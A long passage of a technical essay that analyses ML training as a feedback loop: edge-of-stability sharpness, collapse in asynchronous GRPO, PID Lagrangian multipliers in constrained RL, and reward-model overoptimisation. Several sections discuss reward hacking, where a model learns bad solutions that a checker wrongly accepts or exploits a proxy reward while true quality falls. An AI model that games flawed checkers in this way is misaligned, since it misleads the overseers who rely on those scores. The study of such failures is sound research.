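The loss can keep falling for thousands of steps after oscillation begins, because the parameters swing across the steepest direction while still descending in the others. Damian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the run stays close to the path gradient descent would take if the sharpness were not allowed to exceed 2/η. The oscillation enforces this limit. A jumpy loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a developer has set the step size too high.

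The proof covers only one unstable direction, and self-stabilisation has limits. In Itin's experiments, some runs of a 32-layer image network collapsed at large step sizes, and optimisers that shrink large steps early prevented the collapse. So there is a step size at which training fails, but the formula 2/λ doesn't give it, no matter when λ is measured.

Self-stabilisation explains why the sharpness stays near 2/η, but not why so many runs get there. Litman approaches this through an exact formula for the change in loss on each step:

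change in loss = −(step length)² × (2 − ηr) / (2η),

where r is the average curvature along the step, with more weight on its beginning. The loss falls if ηr is below 2 and rises if it is above. Since the loss can fall only by a finite amount in total, a run that keeps taking sizeable steps must have an average r close to 2/η, with long steps counting for more. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 steps, this average approached 2/η at all four step sizes tested. The argument doesn't force a run to the edge if its steps shrink quickly enough as it settles into a minimum, so it doesn't fully explain the rise in sharpness.

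### How well the limit predicts the sharpness

Lee and Lee, who analysed momentum as a filter, also tested how accurately the theory predicts the edge of stability for different optimisers. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with full batches, using 13 optimisers and five step sizes for each. For each run, they divided the observed loop gain in the steepest direction by the optimiser's predicted limit, so a ratio of 1 means the run was at that limit.

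| Optimiser | Observed gain divided by predicted limit |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0.90 to 1.62 |
| Gradient descent with standard momentum | 0.95 (median) |
| Adam | 0.96 (median) |
| Gradient descent with two-stage smoothing | up to 2.65 |
| AdaGrad | up to 21.07 |

Adam and AdaGrad rescale each parameter's step according to the size of its past gradients. The score for plain gradient descent rose steadily with the step size. AdaGrad's score rose from 1.42 to 21.07 as the step size went from 0.01 to 0.1.

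Training can run at 21 times its stability limit because the limit is calculated for updates that point in the direction of greatest curvature, and many don't. When Lee and Lee used the curvature along the actual updates instead, AdaGrad scored 1.00 and plain gradient descent 0.98. I wouldn't infer much from how close these are to 1, because the new score equals 1 whenever a step leaves the loss unchanged, so any run whose loss hovers between rising and falling will score about 1, whatever the cause. The result does establish that most of the discrepancy comes from the direction of the updates, so a developer who calculated a safety margin from sharpness alone could be wrong by a factor of 20.

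Nearly all real training uses batches of data, and the sharpness then levels off below 2/η. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive the size of the gap by adding noise to the equations for x and y:

gap = ηcσ² / (4a),

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in the steepest direction. The swings still need the same average size to stop the sharpness from rising. Noise supplies part of the swing, so they reach that size at a lower sharpness. Halving the batch size roughly doubles σ² and therefore the gap. The formula agreed with measurements on three types of image network. A different quantity does reach 2/η in noisy training, namely the average curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's own gradient.

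The stability limit has no visible effect over much of the range of step sizes. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with ten optimisers on batches of 4,096 images, for 200,000 steps per run, and varied the step size from one ten-millionth to the order of 1. Once the step sizes were adjusted for optimisers whose momentum enlarges every step, all ten gave almost identical results at low step sizes and reduced the loss only a little. In the middle range the loss fell much faster and the sharpness grew, but the choice of optimiser still hardly mattered. The sharpness fell in inverse proportion to the step size only at the top of the range, where its level depended on the optimiser's filter as the feedback theory predicts.

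### Reinforcement learning on old samples

Delay matters most in reinforcement learning, because language models take a long time to write long answers. If every update waits for the slowest answer in the batch, expensive processors sit idle. Many developers, including Mellum 2's, therefore use asynchronous training, in which generation and updating run at the same time. They accept that some answers will come from an older version of the model.

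Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied step size and delay together. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. They trained two Llama models, with about 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems with an automatic checker. The copy of the model that wrote the answers received new parameters only every S updates, so the answers were between 0 and S − 1 updates old. Both models gave the same results. The table shows the number of updates before the reward collapsed.

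| S | Step size 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | No collapse | No collapse |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | No collapse |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on S times the step size, as the delay formula for gradient descent predicts. The average answer is (S − 1)/2 updates old, and for that delay the formula gives a limit of 2 sin(π/(2S)), or roughly π/S. Raising S from 8 to 32 should therefore cut the largest stable step size by a factor of four. With the larger model, further runs at S = 32 were stable at 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, so the actual factor is between 2 and about 6. Nobody measured the curvature, so the formula can predict only this ratio, not the limits themselves.

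The runs didn't collapse in the way the formula predicts. A delayed gradient should produce growing swings with a period of 2S updates, and these should cause a collapse sooner the further the gain is above the limit. In these runs, the reward rose and then dropped abruptly. At any given step size, the collapse came at the same update whether the run was just past the limit or far past it. The times in the table are less exact than they look, because the researchers could detect a collapse only when the answer-writing copy received new parameters. At S = 32, a recorded time of 32 means the collapse could have come at any point in the first 32 updates. But the times at S = 8 are four times as precise and show the same pattern.

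Song and colleagues explain the collapse as a drift sustained by positive feedback. If old answers bias the updates towards the direction in which the model has just been moving, the model keeps moving that way. Their optimiser normalises the size of its updates, so the drift has a roughly constant speed, and the model collapses once it has moved too far for the old answers to guide its updates reliably. This is closer to the bank whose predictions cause defaults than to the oscillating navigation app. Unlike in the bank's case, smaller steps can prevent the collapse, because they also shrink the bias.

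The strength of optimisation, measured as S times the step size, determined whether a run collapsed. The timing of the collapse was determined by the amount of optimisation, measured as the number of updates times the step size. Every collapse in the table came at an amount of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and a third model, Qwen3-8B, collapsed at twice that amount.

Lowering the step size can therefore seem to prevent a collapse when it only delays it. At S = 32, a tenfold reduction moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320, so a run stopped at update 300 would have looked stable. A further reduction of 20% prevented the collapse, at least for the roughly 1,400 updates that Song and colleagues ran. They tested most settings only once, though three repeats with the larger model at S = 32 gave the same collapse times.

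Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, kept the step size fixed and trained Qwen3-1.7B on answers that were 0, 8, 16 or 32 updates old. The run with fresh answers was stable. The other runs collapsed sooner the older their answers were, at about updates 220, 150 and 130, and didn't recover. Song and colleagues used a different model and a different pattern of delay, and either might explain why their result differed.

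In both studies, successive gradients pointed in increasingly similar directions before a collapse. Xu and colleagues saw this 40 updates before the collapse when training on answers 8 updates old, and 70 updates before it with answers 16 updates old. Song and colleagues found that this signal gave little warning in runs just past the limit. A rising score does not rule out a collapse either. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a run on answers 8 updates old reached a benchmark score of about 0.34, higher than the 0.30 of a run on answers 1 update old, but then fell to 0.14.

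### Delay and mismatch

Old answers cause trouble partly because the current model would write them with a different probability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stable Asynchrony* that this mismatch occurs even without delay, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. An answer can also be many updates old and cause almost no mismatch if the updates were tiny.

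The standard correction for mismatch is to weight each answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. With exact weights, the average update is the same as it would be with fresh answers, so on average the loop has no delay. But the weights add noise, because each one is a product over all the tokens in an answer. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the answer's weight is about 145. In a batch of 100 answers where 99 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, that one answer dominates the update, and the batch is only as informative as about 4 independent answers.

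Capping the weights reduces the noise that delay causes when the weights are exact. With a cap of 8, the same batch is worth about 70 answers. But *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that clipping the weights can introduce bias, since the average update no longer matches the one fresh answers would give. The cap therefore brings back some of the error caused by the answers' age.

Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers up to 10 updates old with the weights capped at 8, and training still collapsed. The effective number of answers per batch fell first, then the mismatch rose sharply and reward and accuracy dropped. Their remedy multiplies the step size by the square root of the effective share of the batch, relative to its normal value. In the uncapped example, this would cut the step to about a fifth. Together with a second change that reduces noise,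 the remedy kept training stable with answers up to 128 updates old. In a task with long answers and tool use, with a delay of two updates, it reached the accuracy of ordinary training in 42 hours instead of 105. A run with capped weights alone collapsed at the same delay.

How old the answers can be therefore depends heavily on the method and the task. *COPC* (2026) reports stable training on answers 64 updates old, using a correction that ignores some tokens with extreme weights and limits the influence of others, while most competing methods collapsed late in training. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) concludes that the usual demand for nearly fresh answers is too conservative, provided that the algorithm deals with the instability explicitly. But old answers can do harm even when training does not collapse. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), runs that admitted older answers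 learned more slowly at first.

It's still unclear how much of the damage comes from delay itself. Xu and colleagues argue that the main cause is the alignment of successive gradients, rather than mismatch alone, and their method weakens the part of each update that repeats the last one. It stabilised training, but so did the method of Huang and colleagues, which is based on a different diagnosis. Because both methods restrain suspect updates, their success is weak evidence for either diagnosis. Delay could also produce the alignment by causing a slow oscillation, in which successive gradients would agree most of the time. The role of S times the step size doesn't settle the question either, because delay theory predicts it, but mismatch also grows with the number and size of updates. An experiment that changed the age of the answers while holding the measured mismatch constant would help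 to separate the effects of delay and mismatch.

### Stable training towards a wrong target

When the larger Llama model's runs collapsed, the reward in training and the score on held-out problems fell together. In overoptimisation the reward would have kept rising, so the collapses look like failures of the training process, and keeping S times the step size low prevented them. But a checker scored the held-out problems too. If it had accepted bad solutions that happened to end in the right number, the model would have learned to write them in a stable run, and neither the reward nor the held-out score would have revealed the problem.

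The experiments on step size have the same limitation, since the training loss treats every label as correct. Kwag and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels. They trained a network to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 images and tracked four groups of 50: typical images, borderline images, images altered to be very unusual, and typical images with the wrong label. When a run reached the edge of stability, they continued it as two copies. One kept the same step size, and the other used half, which moved it away from the edge for a time.

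At equal values of step size times number of steps, the copy at the edge had made more progress on the unusual and mislabelled images and less on the typical and borderline ones. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it made more progress only on the mislabelled images. The trade-off also appeared with other networks and optimisers, but weakened as the number of classes grew. A lower loss on a mislabelled image means that the network has learned the wrong label more thoroughly. The larger step size therefore sped up the learning of wrong labels while the run stayed bounded and its measured loss kept falling.

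## Experiments on penalties that adjust themselves during training

A developer who sets a step size doesn't know what loop gain it will produce, because the gain depends on curvature, which changes during training. A penalty that adjusts itself is closer to an engineer's control loop. The developer specifies the set point and how strongly the penalty responds to error, and the training program measures that error at every update.

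### A multiplier as a controller

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, to earn as much reward as possible while keeping an average cost within a limit. For a robot, the cost might be the number of collisions per run. Training maximises

reward − m × (cost − limit),

where m is the multiplier. After each round of experience, the program adds α × (cost − limit) to m, but never lets m fall below zero. Because m accumulates the error, this is integral action, and a settled loop with m above zero holds the measured cost exactly at the limit. With a fixed penalty, a developer would have to guess which weight produces that cost.

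The drawback is that m adjusts too late. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes down to the limit. It then keeps pushing the cost down, and starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit.

A robot with a speed limit shows how large the resulting swings are. Let x be its average speed in centimetres per second. The reward is highest at 100 and has curvature a, and the cost is c times the speed, so c is the constraint's sensitivity. With a step size of η for the policy, the updates are

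x(t+1) = x(t) + η[a(100 − x(t)) − c m(t)]

m(t+1) = m(t) + α[c x(t) − limit].

Let u and v be the distances of x and m from their settling values. For small steps, u changes at the rate −η(au + cv) and v changes at the rate αcu. Differentiating the first expression and substituting the second gives

u″ + ηa u′ + ηαc² u = 0,

which is the equation of a weight on a damped spring. The friction is ηa and the stiffness is ηαc². Platt and Barr analysed an oscillator of this kind in 1988. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, writes its damping ratio, ζ, as

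ζ = a / (2c√r), where r = α/η.

At ζ = 1 or more, the speed settles without overshoot. Below that, a change in the limit makes the speed overshoot by a fraction exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) of the change.

The table assumes a = c = 1 and η = 0.001, and covers two disturbances. In one, the developer cuts the limit from 50 to 48. In the other, the limit stays the same but the speed favoured by the reward rises from 100 to 110, as might happen when a robot learns a new skill.

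| r | Damping ratio | Overshoot after the limit is cut | Largest excess over the limit after the reward changes | Thousands of updates to settle within 1% after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | None | 9.6 | 457 |
| 0.25 | 1 | None | 7.4 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 60% | 2.5 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 85% | 0.9 | 9 |

At r = 100, the speed drops from 50 to 46.3 after the cut and then climbs back to 49.5, well above the new limit. Once r reaches about 1, a faster multiplier no longer shortens the settling time, because the friction, ηa, doesn't contain α. But it continues to reduce the violation that follows a change in the reward, because m catches up sooner with the stronger incentive to speed. The damping ratio determines how much of each swing carries over into the next, while the size of the first swing depends on what disturbed the loop.

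Baelde shows that the loop also becomes unstable, with swings that grow, if αc² exceeds a, which in this example means α above 1. Almost all of this restriction comes from a one-step delay, because m responds to the cost of the policy before its latest update. If the program measured the new policy's cost before changing m, the same equations would be stable up to an α of about 4,000. The ringing at r = 100 would remain, because it comes from the two accumulators.

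### Oscillation in simulated robots

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, looked for these swings in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move towards goals among hazards, and touching a hazard adds to the cost. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged walker with 12 joints. With the standard multiplier, the researchers saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the environments. In one run, the cost and multiplier curves were a quarter of a cycle apart, which is characteristic of badly tuned integral control.

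Their remedy was a PID controller, the most common type in industry. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The multiplier becomes the sum of three terms: one proportional to the current violation, one to the accumulated violation, and one to the rate at which the cost is rising. In the spring equation, a proportional gain of k raises the friction from ηa to η(a + kc²), so the damping ratio becomes

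(a + kc²) / (2c√r).

With a = c = 1 and r = 100, k = 1 doubles the damping ratio to 0.1, and k = 9 raises it to 0.5. The proportional term adds damping because it disappears as soon as the violation does, when the accumulated term is still near its peak.

Adding the proportional term to the walker's training removed most of the oscillation at four cost limits, with little loss of reward. Stooke and colleagues repeated the comparison in four environments, with four runs per setting, and the benefit held in all four over a wide range of integral gains. This is good evidence for the feedback model because they changed only the control law, and the measured oscillation shrank as the equation predicts.

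The derivative term is harder to explain with the linear model, where it acts like extra mass. It makes the policy respond more slowly without adding friction, so it should lower the damping ratio. In the experiments, it removed overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. However, Stooke and colleagues let it respond only to rising costs, an asymmetry the linear model doesn't include.

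One result seems to contradict the damping formula. When the researchers raised the integral gain without a proportional term, the cost oscillations became faster and smaller and finally vanished. Baelde calls this an unresolved puzzle and conjectures that the reward pressure varies only within a limited range of frequencies, and that a fast enough multiplier oscillates above that range. If so, the oscillations should first grow and then shrink as the gain rises.

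The speed-limit example suggests a simpler explanation. In Safety Gym the limit is constant and the main disturbance is the policy's growing skill at earning reward. For that kind of disturbance, the excess in the table falls steadily from 9.6 to 0.9 as r rises, even though the damping gets worse. The swings in cost also get faster. A finer sweep of the integral gain could distinguish between the two explanations, since the simpler one predicts no initial growth.

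A high integral gain still reduced the robots' reward in the long run, although they stayed close to the limit. At a gain of 0.1, the penalty's share of the objective jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, partly in response to noise in the measured cost, so the policy kept alternating between two goals.

### Why the default multipliers are fast

Most convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning assume that the multiplier moves much more slowly than the policy, so r is far below 1. In August 2026, Baelde checked the default settings in three widely used codebases and found that r was 167 in OpenAI's safety-starter-agents and 117 in both OmniSafe and Safe-Policy-Optimization. With a = c, the formula gives overshoots of 86% to 89% for these ratios.

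Those overshoot figures are probably too high, because the ratios are upper bounds. All three programs change the multiplier once per round of experience but take many policy steps in that round. If a program took 40 policy steps per round, a nominal ratio of 117 would effectively be about 3, and the overshoot would be about 38%. The ratio of a to c in a typical task is also unknown, so the defaults show that ringing is likely but not how strong it would be.

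Developers choose fast multipliers because a slow one leaves the constraint violated for a long time. In the example, r = 0.01 never overshoots but takes 457,000 updates to settle after the limit changes. The proofs guarantee where training ends up, but a developer who cares about safety during training also needs the violations along the way to be short.

### Resonance from mismatched estimates

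A fast multiplier creates another risk when the environment changes in a regular cycle. Baelde's motivating example is a program that buys online advertising and must spend a fixed budget over a day. The same bid buys a different amount of advertising at 3 a.m. than at 9 p.m., so the constraint's sensitivity, c, rises and falls every day.

In all three codebases, the policy's update uses a cost critic, a network trained to predict costs, because the update depends on how each action affects the cost. The multiplier's update uses the raw measured cost, which doesn't lag behind a changing environment as a critic trained on past data does.

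To see why the difference matters, let c₁ be the sensitivity in the policy's update and c₂ the one in the measured cost, and define the energy of the oscillation as αu² + ηv². This energy changes at the rate

−2ηαa u² + 2ηα(c₂ − c₁)uv.

If c₁ and c₂ are equal, the second term vanishes and the energy cannot grow, however much the environment varies. If they differ, the second term can add energy. The product uv changes sign every quarter of a cycle, so it completes two cycles for each cycle of the loop. A mismatch that changes sign in step with uv adds energy in every half-cycle, as a child keeps a swing going by shifting weight twice per cycle.

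This resonance starts when the mismatch, as a fraction of c, exceeds roughly four times the damping ratio. With a = c, the threshold is 0.2 at r = 100. At r = 1 it is 2, the largest possible mismatch, so the resonance is practically impossible. In simulations of the two equations at r = 100, oscillations faded at a mismatch of 0.15 and grew at 0.20. They still faded when both sensitivities varied together by 90%. With OmniSafe's default step sizes and c near 1, the most dangerous cycle lasts about 970 updates. At one update per minute, that is roughly 16 hours, which is worryingly close to a day.

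Baelde then trained a small neural agent on a one-step task whose cost sensitivity followed a sine wave. The critic learned only the average sensitivity because it trained on a store of 5,000 past attempts that covered many cycles, but the multiplier responded to the last 10 steps, so the wave affected it. Baelde counted a run as locked if its multiplier settled into a large oscillation at half the wave's frequency.

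| Setting | Variation in sensitivity | Runs that locked |
|---|---|---|
| r = 100, at the resonant frequency | 40% | 10 of 10 |
| r = 10, at the same frequency | 40% | 0 of 10 |
| r = 10, at its own resonant frequency | 80% | 9 of 10 |
| r = 1, at all five frequencies tested | 80% | 0 of 50 |

These results matched predictions that Baelde had fixed before seeing the data. When a modified critic also received the current phase of the wave, none of 75 runs locked. Delay also contributed. In a linear model fitted to one version of the agent, averaging the cost over 10 steps cut the damping ratio from 0.063 to 0.034.

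The damage was moderate. The average cost stayed within its limit in every setting at r = 100, and the reward fell from 0.248 to 0.227 at the resonant frequency. The task had only one action to learn, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often it affects larger systems.

### Where the PID prediction failed

The linear theory predicted that adding a proportional term would double the agent's resonance threshold at r = 100, from a 15% variation in sensitivity to 30%. PID agents should therefore still have locked at a variation of 40%, but only 2 of 50 did, compared with 29 of 50 plain agents over the same five frequencies.

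Baelde attributes the failure to the rule that a multiplier can't be negative. The varying sensitivity also pushes the cost directly up and down, which makes the multiplier swing at the wave's frequency. According to the linear theory, the multiplier should swing by 0.77 either side of an average of 0.70, which would take it below zero. The plain agent's multiplier was at zero a quarter of the time. This saturation interrupts the build-up that resonance depends on.

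In a further test with smaller variations, the linear theory predicted that 16 of 20 PID agents would lock at the resonant frequency. A simulation that included the floor predicted 9, but only 2 locked. The floor therefore explains only part of the gap. The floor also didn't always help, since plain agents locked at three frequencies where the linear theory predicted that oscillations would fade.

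PID control suppressed the resonance here, but not for the reason its designers would have given. It recovered only about a quarter of the reward lost at the resonant frequency, because the multiplier still oscillated with the wave. The modified critic recovered about half.

Baelde mainly recommends giving the policy and the multiplier the same cost estimate, which removes the resonance at any r. The simplest way to do this is to use the critic's estimate for the multiplier too. If the critic underestimates the cost by a constant amount, the loop will hold the estimate at the limit and the true cost above the limit by that amount. This error can still be preferable to the instability, because the developer can measure it by comparing the critic's estimate with the raw cost, then shift the limit to compensate.

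### Gains that don't carry over between tasks

PID control has more settings than the standard multiplier, and other researchers have had mixed results with it. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the two, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, both earned the same reward. PID had a lower average cost (13.7 versus 16.7), but the worst 1% of its runs had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for the standard multiplier.

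*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports a larger comparison on nine tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per method.

| Task | Reward, standard multiplier | Reward, PID |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (navigation) | 21.8 | 6.4 |
| CarGoal (navigation) | 27.7 | 6.2 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 1,841 | 2,798 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 607 | 1,579 |

On PointGoal the PID version had a higher cost as well as a lower reward, so it didn't lose reward by being more careful. The same method was among the best on one kind of task and among the worst on another. Poorly matched gains would explain this, but Belouadah and colleagues didn't try different PID gains, so the comparison doesn't show whether the problem was bad tuning or a weakness of the method.

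In theory, tuning should be difficult because the damping ratio depends on a and c, which belong to the task and not to the controller. Stooke and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying all the rewards in a task by 10. The best policy stayed the same, but the training dynamics changed as if they had divided the controller's gains by 10. When they rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, training was almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

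*CSPO* applies a related correction, adding a penalty proportional to the current violation divided by the square of the cost gradient's size, but only while the policy is over the limit. In the spring equation, a proportional gain of k adds kc² to the damping term a, so dividing by c² keeps the added damping the same whether the cost responds steeply or weakly to the policy. Belouadah and colleagues report that the method outperformed every alternative on the four navigation tasks, and training curves for two of the nine tasks show smaller swings in cost. However, the method has its own setting, which they set to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion.

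The problem is harder with several constraints, because each has its own multiplier and all the multipliers act on the same policy. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, argue that their effects can cancel out or reinforce each other, and that reinforcement can make the multipliers oscillate. They cite an earlier judgement that tuning can be "as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

### Adaptive KL penalties

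Ziegler and colleagues built their controller for the KL weight, β, to make runs comparable rather than to prevent oscillation, but it is the same kind of feedback loop.

The spring equation approximates this controller's behaviour. If the reward is normally distributed over the reference model's outputs, the KL of the best policy equals the reward's variance divided by 2β², so raising β by 1% lowers the KL by 2%. At the controller's gain of 0.1, a policy that responded instantly would lose 20% of any small error per update, without overshoot. A real policy responds more slowly. If it closes 1% of the remaining gap per update, the damping ratio is 1/(2√(0.2 × 100)), or 0.11, and a small change in the target KL causes an overshoot of about 70%. Clipping weakens the controller's response to large errors, so they oscillate less but take longer to correct. These figures depend on the policy's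 response time, which is assumed here and varies with the model and the step size.

*Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) uses a PID controller to adjust the KL weight of an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and videos. The target is a KL of 0.15 per token, within a range of 0.10 to 0.20. During 8,000 updates on unlabelled questions, the median KL was about 0.16 and the 95th percentile about 0.19, while accuracy rose from 73.0% to 76.5%. Without KL control, the KL rose above 0.40 and accuracy collapsed.

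That comparison shows the model needed some restraint, but not that it needed feedback, let alone proportional and derivative terms. A fixed β or a purely integral controller might have done as well. Zhou mentions oscillation as a possible weakness after abrupt changes in the data, but does not measure it under a simpler controller.

This phase also uses an unusual reference model, a running average of the model's own recent parameters. Each update gives the newest parameters a weight of 1%, so the reference trails the model by roughly 100 updates. Holding the KL to this trailing reference limits how fast the model changes, but the model could keep its KL at exactly 0.15 and still drift arbitrarily far from where it started.

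### A voucher budget for service agents

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, trained language models to handle complaints about food deliveries. An agent could offer a voucher, which pleases customers but costs money, so the company wanted vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations. Another language model played the customers and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter agent.

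| Penalty on vouchers | Share of conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adjusted in proportion to the relative error | 34.5% | Not stated in the text |
| PID | 30.8% | 2.74 |

Gao and colleagues say that the voucher rate oscillates without PID control, but the end result alone is weak evidence for that. An integral controller that had settled would have no error left on its training customers, so 34.5% could mean that the loop was still oscillating, that it was slow to settle, or that the test customers differed from the training customers. The last is a serious possibility because the same PID-trained agent gave vouchers in 30.8% of conversations with a difficult group of customers and 34.6% with an easier group, a gap as large as the one between the two controllers.

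The controller in the paper also differs from a standard PID controller. Its formula adds all three terms to the previous value of the multiplier, which therefore accumulates them. The term labelled proportional acts as an integral term, the derivative term acts as a proportional term, and the integral term accumulates the error twice. Only the derivative term would then add the damping that Stooke and colleagues got from their proportional term, and the double accumulation would add more lag. If the program follows the printed formula, its gains don't have their usual meanings.

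### Predicting the next correction

Safety training can also use a multiplier, to enforce a minimum safety score while maximising a helpfulness score. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that standard theory often guarantees only that the average of the models produced during training is good. However, developers release the last model, which may come from any point in an oscillation.

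Their simplest example has no curvature. The policy and the multiplier then circle around the solution, and each step takes them slightly further away, whatever the step size. The damping formula gives the same result, since a = 0 means no friction, and αc² exceeds a for every α above zero. A KL penalty adds some curvature, but possibly not enough. In a test with two possible answers, a KL weight of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, the standard method kept oscillating. A linear calculation also gives oscillations, which grow by about 2% per step near the solution if the program updates the policy and the multiplier at the same time.

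The proposed remedy, called an optimistic method, corrects each update with a prediction of the next gradient. In the language-model version, the multiplier's step uses twice the current violation minus the previous one. Adding up these steps gives the accumulated violation plus the current violation, which is integral plus proportional control with equal gains. This is the remedy of Stooke and colleagues, derived differently. The optimistic method settled in the two-answer test, and Li and colleagues prove that it converges when the program can choose the probability of every answer directly. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to within some distance of the solution.

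They also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model, with step sizes chosen to make the standard method unstable. The step size was 0.00005 for the policy and 0.5 for the multiplier. The nominal ratio of 10,000 isn't comparable with the earlier ratios, because the program adjusted the logarithm of the multiplier. The optimistic method met the safety requirement and kept a competitive reward, while the standard method ended with worse safety scores. Li and colleagues measured oscillation in the two-answer test, but for the language model they report reward and safety, not the size or period of any swings. The experiment is also weak evidence about ordinary settings, because they chose the step sizes to cause instability.

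Training and the final evaluation used the same models to score helpfulness and safety. If the safety model had missed some kind of harmful answer, even a perfectly damped multiplier would have held the wrong quantity at its limit, and the evaluation would not have revealed the error.

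## Experiments on optimising harder against a proxy reward

Testing a proxy such as that safety model requires an independent measure of quality. Human judgement is the natural choice, but tracking true quality through a whole training run would take a very large number of human ratings.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, taken from the work of Ouyang and colleagues. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. They treated the gold score as true quality and did not use it directly in the optimisation.

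The experiments increased the optimisation in two ways, by raising n in best-of-n sampling and by running reinforcement learning for longer. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

### The fitted curves

Two formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the starting model's average:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

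Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that differ by method and proxy. Roughly, a measures how much optimising against the proxy improves quality at first, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gold score of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gold score of b times that distance.

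The paper graphs a and b without listing their values, so this best-of-n example uses the round numbers a = 1 and b = 0.25. The gold score then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL of 4 and an n of about 147. It is 0.83 at n = 10, 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000, and it returns to zero at about n = 24 million.

Every curve has the same shape relative to its own peak, whatever a and b are. The table shows improvement as a share of the improvement at the peak.

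| KL divided by the KL at the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

If the formulas hold, a developer doesn't need to find the peak exactly. Missing it by a factor of two in KL, in either direction, loses at most about 17% of the improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

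A better proxy moves the peak to a much higher KL. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was the same for proxies of every size, while b shrank as the proxy grew. With a = 0.6, for example, cutting b from 0.2 to 0.17 moves the peak from a KL of 55 to 157 and raises it from 1.48 to 2.13. Training the proxy on more labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

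The size of the language model mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Loop gain depends on the controlled system as well as the controller, so an engineer would expect a change in that system to move the stability limit. Here, changing the model in training hardly moved the peak, while changing the sensor did, although two model sizes are too few to show a general rule.

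### What the KL penalty changed

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A heavier penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, which is equivalent to stopping early, so it limited optimisation without raising the highest gold score training could reach. It also raised the proxy score at each distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

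An idealised algorithm behaves in the same way. Suppose each update multiplies every answer's probability by exp(step size × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After t updates, the original probabilities have been multiplied by exp(step size × t × reward) and rescaled, which gives the exact optimum for a KL penalty with weight β = 1/(step size × t). A run without a penalty therefore passes through the optima for smaller and smaller β. The table of optima for Gans's three-output example, with its rare exploit, also describes such a run. At a step size of 0.1, average acceptability would peak after about 286 updates, and the model would be worse than the untrained one after about 1,250.

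Real training can depart from this ideal, and Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be sensitive to the training settings. Coste et al. (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, improved the sensor by replacing the single proxy with a cautious combination of scores from several reward models. Adding a small KL penalty, which limits the amount of optimisation, then prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance.

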